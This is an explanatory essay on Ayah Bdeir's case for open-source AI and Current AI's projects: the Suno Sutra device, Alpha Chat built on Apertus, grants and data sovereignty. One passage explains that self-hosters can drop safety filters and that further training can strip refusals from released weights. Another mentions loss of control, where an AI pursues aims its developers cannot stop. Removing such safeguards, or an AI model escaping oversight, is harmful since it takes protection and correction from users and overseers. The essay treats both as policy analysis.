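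Her second premise was that AI exists because of open source, and that it is wrong for companies to take decades of shared work and close it off. She is broadly right about the history, since developers train models using open libraries such as PyTorch and data from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. But AI also needed private money and proprietary chips.

The moral conclusion is harder to defend. Many open-source licences let anyone build a closed product on the code, and the Open Source Hardware Definition that Bdeir helped organise does not let designers exclude commercial users. Programmers who chose such terms agreed to this outcome. People whose writing is in a web archive have a stronger grievance because they never agreed to anything, but that is at least as good a reason to require consent or payment as to make models open.

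The third premise was that technology is imperfect, so people must be able to examine it when it fails. This is the strongest of the three, particularly for her examples of police departments, immigration offices and war. A person flagged by a faulty system cannot contest the result if nobody outside the company can inspect the system.

Even so, François and colleagues note that auditors can trace the workings of a closed model if its owner gives them access, so publication is only one way to allow inspection. Finding out how a police force used a model requires the force's records, even if the model is open. Inspection does the most good when someone can then correct the fault in every copy, which nobody can do once the weights are released.

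### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can change the model for every user at once, or switch it off. If the company has published the model's weights, it cannot control the copies other people have downloaded, and a corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it. Published circuit designs cannot be recalled either, but anyone who wants the device still has to buy the parts and build it.

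The safeguards are no more secure. Some are filters that run alongside the model, and a user who hosts the model can leave them out. Others are refusal behaviors that the developer trained into the weights, and further training can weaken or remove them. Basdevant and colleagues listed this problem among their unresolved questions. Their principle that safety belongs to the whole system makes the problem harder, because anyone who downloads the weights decides what else the system includes.

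How much this matters depends on what the released models can do, and they have come close to the best closed ones. In their paper, updated in April 2025, François and colleagues already described open models as nearly on par. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, said that Kimi K3 matched leading American closed models on several benchmarks at a fraction of the running cost. It put the average performance gap between open-weight and top closed models at 3.3 per cent. An average over benchmarks is weak evidence of any particular dangerous skill, but with a gap this small, a developer can no longer assume that a released model is too weak to do serious harm.

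Advocates of openness gave their fullest recent reply in a public letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories, including Mozilla. *Openness as Antidote*, from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, says the letter was written after a security breach and urged the US administration not to restrict open models prematurely. According to 杨's summary in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, the letter argues that outsiders can break into or misuse closed models, that these models can fail without anyone outside noticing, and that concentrating advanced AI in a few of them makes these risks worse.

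Some signatories had a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. But support for the basic position went beyond them. OpenAI signed later, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Anthropic also opposed blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

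The letter's argument shows that closed models also carry risks. It does not address the point about recall, because the owner of a compromised closed model can usually still repair it, unless someone has stolen the weights.

A more careful reply is to assess marginal risk, which is the harm that released weights make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed this test in February 2024 and found insufficient evidence of added risk in many of the cases they examined. Basdevant and colleagues included the test in their survey. The test is the right one, but its results soon go out of date. A finding about the models of early 2024 does not apply to K3, and a developer has to get the answer right before release because a release cannot be undone.

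Bdeir has not answered this objection directly. The dangers she named in the interview were bias, the use of AI by police and immigration departments and in the wars in Gaza and Lebanon, and control of the technology by "a handful of companies". Her Mozilla essay added deception, harassment and the extraction of private information. In most of these cases, the harm comes from an institution or company with power over other people, and outside scrutiny is a natural remedy.

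Bdeir does not appear to have addressed loss of control, the possibility that an advanced AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and that they can no longer stop it. The topic is absent from the essay, the interview and the five research directions of the second Convening, though the work on agents touches on systems that drift from their users' goals. Openness could help here too, since more researchers could look for dangerous tendencies inside a model. But if they found one after the release, the developers could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

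## Current AI: building public-interest AI, from 2026

At Mozilla, Bdeir had proposed public AI as a counterweight to commercial AI. In January 2026 she became chief executive of Current AI, which had funding to try the idea. Martin Tisné, then France's special envoy for public-interest AI, founded the organisation at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, and it was still advertising for its first chief executive that July (Current AI, 2025). Tisné now chairs Current AI and also heads the AI Collaborative, part of the philanthropic network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar.

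### The money

The French government, the AI Collaborative and other backers committed $400 million at the launch. Current AI's press release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists Google, Salesforce and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations among the core partners, but does not list France's share separately. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* puts the French contribution at €100 million, roughly a quarter of the total.

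The larger figure, $2.5 billion, is a target. MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI* says the partners want to raise that amount over five years, including the first $400 million. Expectations had once been higher. A speaker at a committee hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, described the planned foundation as endowed with €2.5 billion. In mid-2026 The Next Web still put the commitments at more than $400 million, which suggests that fundraising has been slow since the launch.

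Current AI made its first grants in June 2026. They went to four organisations and totalled $3.2 million, less than one per cent of the money committed.

### From grants to products

Public-interest AI is built and funded to serve the public rather than to earn a return. Bdeir said of Current AI's backers, "They're not investors, they're funders."

Publishing a model doesn't achieve this by itself. A school can download the weights for free, but it still needs a machine to run them on and someone to maintain it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) therefore argues that open-source AI needs public infrastructure and institutions to deliver it. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* (2024) sets a stricter test, requiring that everyone can afford access, that the public has ultimate control over development, and that permanent funding lets others build on the result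 without fear of losing it.

Current AI will probably find the demand for public control the hardest to meet. Its money comes from a few governments, foundations and companies. Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, found no open calls, eligibility rules or deadlines on Current AI's website, and it advises applicants to make contact and build a relationship. This is common among foundations, but it favours people who already know the funder.

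Tisné originally planned Current AI mainly as a grant-maker. Kahn (2025) reported in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* that Tisné thought public-interest projects were short of data, not computing power. Governments hold medical and administrative records that aren't on the internet, and Tisné wanted to make some of them available without exposing the people in them. He also favoured small models for specific tasks because they use less energy and are easier to check for bias.

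Bdeir kept the grants and put more emphasis on building technology. Her strategy has three parts, which Current AI calls fund, build and bridge. It funds people who make AI tools with local communities. It builds technology that nobody else will pay for because it isn't financially viable, as she told Rest of World in *Open-source AI hardware could weaken Big Tech’s grip on AI*. It bridges scattered projects through shared resources and meetings. She wants the building work to produce a complete public AI stack, from the device to the application, with a partner for each piece.

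### Who controls the device

Bdeir had argued for starting with hardware before she took the job. In June 2025, just after OpenAI bought the device design company Io, she published an essay in *MIT Technology Review* called *Why AI hardware needs to be open*. She objected that a handful of people were again designing the future in secret, and wrote that buyers of a sealed device can only wait for updates and adapt to its features.

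She explained the mechanism at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026, in a session that Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026) transcribed. A company sells a device with an interface that outside developers can use. Start-ups build products on the interface and come to depend on it. The company can then change the terms for all of them, which gives it control over software it didn't write. Her example was the iPhone. She feared the same would happen with smart glasses, home robots and voice assistants, and thought an open device could become a shared base, as Linux did for software.

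She is right about dependence. The patented littleBits connector, for example, gave the company some control over who could make compatible modules. But a company gains this power only once many people own its device. Developers build for devices that have many customers, so an open design that few people use would not reduce lock-in.

She separately objected, on privacy grounds, that such devices record constantly and send the data to company servers. A closed device could also work entirely offline, but openness would let outsiders check that it does.

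### Suno Sutra

Current AI showed its own device, Suno Sutra, at the same session. It is a pocket-sized computer with a camera, microphone and screen, built with Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology programme. Bdeir told the audience that the two organisations were already discussing a partnership when she arrived. She proposed that they make a device people could hold, and the engineers built the prototype in five to six weeks.

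The first application is for people with impaired vision. Suppose a user points the device at a table, presses a button and asks in Hindi what is there. Andrew Tergis, Current AI's lead engineer, described what follows:

1. A speech-recognition model turns the recording into Hindi text.
2. A translation model turns the Hindi text into English.
3. A language model receives the English question together with a photograph of the table, and writes an answer in English.
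4. The translation model turns the answer into Hindi.
5. A speech model reads the Hindi answer aloud.

All of this happens without an internet connection. To make the models fit, Bhashini's engineers quantised them, storing each model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

Errors can build up along such a chain, because a misheard word in the first step means every later step works on the wrong question. If each of the five steps were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would be right only about 77% of the time.

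Bdeir wants the device to serve cultures as well as languages, but the model that composes the answer works from an English translation. Amitabh Nag, who runs Bhashini, recalled that in his native Bengali "everything is eaten", and that children who carry such phrases into another language at school get laughed at. A translation model may remove these differences, and it cannot add local knowledge that the language model lacks.

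Abhishek Singh, who organised the summit, gave an example from a film about women in the Indian state of Jharkhand who label images for an American firm. A young woman labels a worm as harmless because she knows that it eats only dying leaves, but her manager insists that it is a pest. An AI system trained on the manager's label could tell a farmer in perfect Hindi that the worm is a pest.

The main public evidence that Suno Sutra works is the demonstration. The device correctly named three chocolate bars when Tergis asked in English, and it also answered in Hindi. Shalindra Pal Singh of Bhashini said that quantising had not reduced accuracy, but he gave no measurements on stage. Nag said that Bhashini handles 15 million requests a day, but that figure is for its central system of 200 graphics processors and is little evidence of how well a handheld device works. A useful test would have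 blind users ask about unfamiliar rooms in all 22 languages, sometimes with background noise.

NewsX's *BHASHINI launches VYOMA Challenge to build offline AI solutions in Indian languages* calls Suno Sutra a reference device, meaning a working example for others to develop. Current AI and Bhashini planned to publish the designs on GitHub and have invited start-ups, students and independent inventors to improve the hardware and find new uses. Entrants to the VYOMA challenge are also asked to make the models more efficient, according to *Digital India BHASHINI Division, Current AI and Kalpa Impact launch VYOMA*. Bdeir's suggestions at the summit included a crop adviser for farmers, a toy that keeps a child's data at home, and a larger solar-powered version.

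The device uses a big supplier's hardware, Nvidia's Jetson, which is a small commercial computer for AI. Tergis said the software also works on other hardware. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), Bhashini's platform combines open and proprietary models. A developer who copies the published design would therefore need to check each model's licence.

### Alpha Chat and Apertus

In July 2026 Current AI released a chatbot, Alpha Chat, in Geneva. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks, each contributing a part such as a model, safety tools or computing power. Alpha Chat was the first result of AI Potluck, a year-long effort to assemble a complete AI product from open-source components.

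EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* describes several ways in which Alpha Chat differs from commercial chatbots. Alpha Chat does not present itself as a person or encourage people to keep talking. Users can see how much time and energy they have used and which tools the system is using during a conversation, and they can delete all their data with one click. These features are a fair example of what different funding makes possible, because a company that earns money from attention or subscriptions has little reason to tell customers that they have been chatting for too long.

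The underlying model is Apertus, which the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich developed with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Current AI chose it after an independent evaluation that compared open-weight models on data origin, openness, governance and language ability. According to *Swiss universities unveil fully open source AI model*, the developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages, and 40 per cent of the data was not in English. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

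According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the model's training data is open, along with its weights and method. This is more than the Open Source AI Definition requires. An outsider who finds a mistake like the one in Bdeir's iftar picture can search Apertus's training texts for its source. Website owners can also look for their own pages in the data, though a page's presence there doesn't mean its owner agreed to its use. The Open Source Initiative's forum reported in *Apertus* that the developers took account of Swiss data protection and copyright law.

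Newer versions are slightly less convenient to download. Hack Apertus, a series of programming contests in six Swiss cities from October 2026 to May 2027, tells entrants they must log in and accept conditions before downloading version 1.5.

Neither EPFL nor The Next Web reported how many people use Alpha Chat or how good its answers are. Seven weeks is a fast start, and Bdeir called the result "proof that we can do ambitious things" through collaboration. The result shows that the parts work together. It is less clear whether anyone would choose Alpha Chat over a commercial product, particularly now that companies give away strong models such as Kimi K3. Free access alone no longer distinguishes a public option. Alpha Chat's published training data and lack of a commercial reason to hold people's attention are better reasons to consider it different.

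Apertus's users include the Basel news site Bajour, which runs it on local machines to prepare political news and search years of parliamentary transcripts, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*. Bajour's editor valued knowing what the newsroom was building on.

### The grants, and data that should stay closed

The four organisations that received the first grants work in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. Their projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, tools for auditing AI systems, and offline tools that keep Indigenous data inside the territory it came from.

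The Amazon project is difficult for an organisation devoted to openness because the project aims to prevent some data from being shared. Bdeir supports that aim. According to The Next Web, she told TechCrunch that technology companies build multilingual models to enlarge their markets "regardless of consent or context". For some Indigenous languages, she said, missionary translations of the Bible became training data before the communities had agreed to anything.

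Data sovereignty is the right of a community or state to decide how others hold and use data about it. Suppose a village in the Amazon records its elders describing medicinal plants, so that a tool can answer questions in their language. If the village publishes the recordings under an open licence, it cannot stop a drug company from using them. Publishing only the weights of a model trained on the recordings would be safer, but models can memorise parts of their training data, and the village could not recall the weights later. To keep control, it may have to withhold both the recordings and the weights.

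This case also complicates the dispute over the definition of open-source AI. If developers could withhold only data that the law forbids them to share, the village might be unable to stop its data from being released, because its refusal may have no legal force. A better rule would also let developers withhold data that a community refuses to share, but not data that a company merely wants to keep secret.

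At the India summit, Tisné suggested a compromise that combines open-source components with tighter control over data. The Amazon project could do this by publishing its software for any community to use and keeping the recordings where they are. The people most affected by errors in the data could then check for them, though outsiders could not.

That leaves the question of who decides for a community. Tisné mentioned the Māori view, as he understood it, that any information about Māori culture is part of that culture. Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy for AI, pointed out that a culture may benefit from being represented in AI while individual artists want payment or the right to refuse, but she had no full solution. Abhishek Singh doubted that one rule could cover every kind of data, since farmers may gain from pooling crop data but patients may not want to share their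 records. Bdeir has conceded that none of the grantees has fully settled who owns the data.

### Scale and corporate money

When TechCrunch asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, Bdeir replied, "Scale is not always the measure. That is the Big Tech paradigm."

This is a good answer for the grants. A speech tool for one Amazonian language succeeds if speakers of that language use it, and Chatham House, the British policy institute, likewise argues that small, community-led AI projects can have real impact. Such work doesn't always need large sums. The Masakhane African Languages Hub's LINGUA Africa programme offers at most $250,000 per project, and Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reported that the programme had received more than 800 applications.

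The answer does not work for the rest of her programme. In February she had told the audience in India that the dominant companies' financial scale and ambition are so great that "if we don't match it", there is no real chance of an alternative. A complete AI stack has to keep up with competitors that spend far more than $400 million, and people will judge a general chatbot against the best one they can get. Current AI can reasonably call its language projects a success while they are small, but its public option would need many more users and much more money.

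The Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google's charitable arm fund LINGUA Africa, so the companies that Current AI wants to offer an alternative to already pay for work in the same field. Google and Salesforce also fund Current AI itself. Rahman (2025) argues in *Is Another AI Possible* that large technology companies shape AI research and policy to their own advantage, though the paper criticizes the industry in general. A funder that expects no financial return can still gain a better reputation or some influence over which projects get money. The audit tools are the most sensitive case, because a thorough auditor would eventually examine Google's systems. There is no sign that any company has interfered. Publishing how much each funder gave and keeping companies out of decisions about audits would make the arrangement easier to trust.

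### Sovereignty as a selling point

Bdeir's earlier arguments for openness were about inclusion, fairness and the right to inspect technology. Now that governments are partners, she also speaks of "resilient AI or frugal AI", which keeps working where connections are poor and resources are short. Her colleagues and partners talk about sovereignty. Tisné told Kahn that every country except the United States and China is in roughly the same position.

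The change of emphasis probably reflects what governments now fear. The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced another €655 million for AI in June 2026 and warned against depending on partners who could cut off access, as Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026) reported. India has favoured open source for decades, partly to lower costs and partly to preserve its sovereignty. A ministry that has stored a model's weights on its own machines can keep using them even if it falls out with the supplier. Open weights appeal to governments because nobody can take them back, which is also why critics worry about them.

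Abhishek Singh listed energy, data centres, chips, models and applications as layers of sovereignty and said no country controls them all. For him, sovereignty in practice means having a choice of suppliers. An open model adds to that choice, but a government still has to buy chips to run it.

Current AI's agreement with the Japanese company Sakana AI, a supporter since the launch, follows this approach. The two plan to build a shared open stack for Japanese and for communities in the Global South that large models serve poorly. Each partner could adapt the common parts without developing a whole system alone.

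A government's sovereignty can also conflict with a community's. A state might regard recordings from an Indigenous territory as a national resource and want to train its own model on them. It could use an open model in the policing and immigration work that Bdeir has warned about, and no open licence would let her forbid it.
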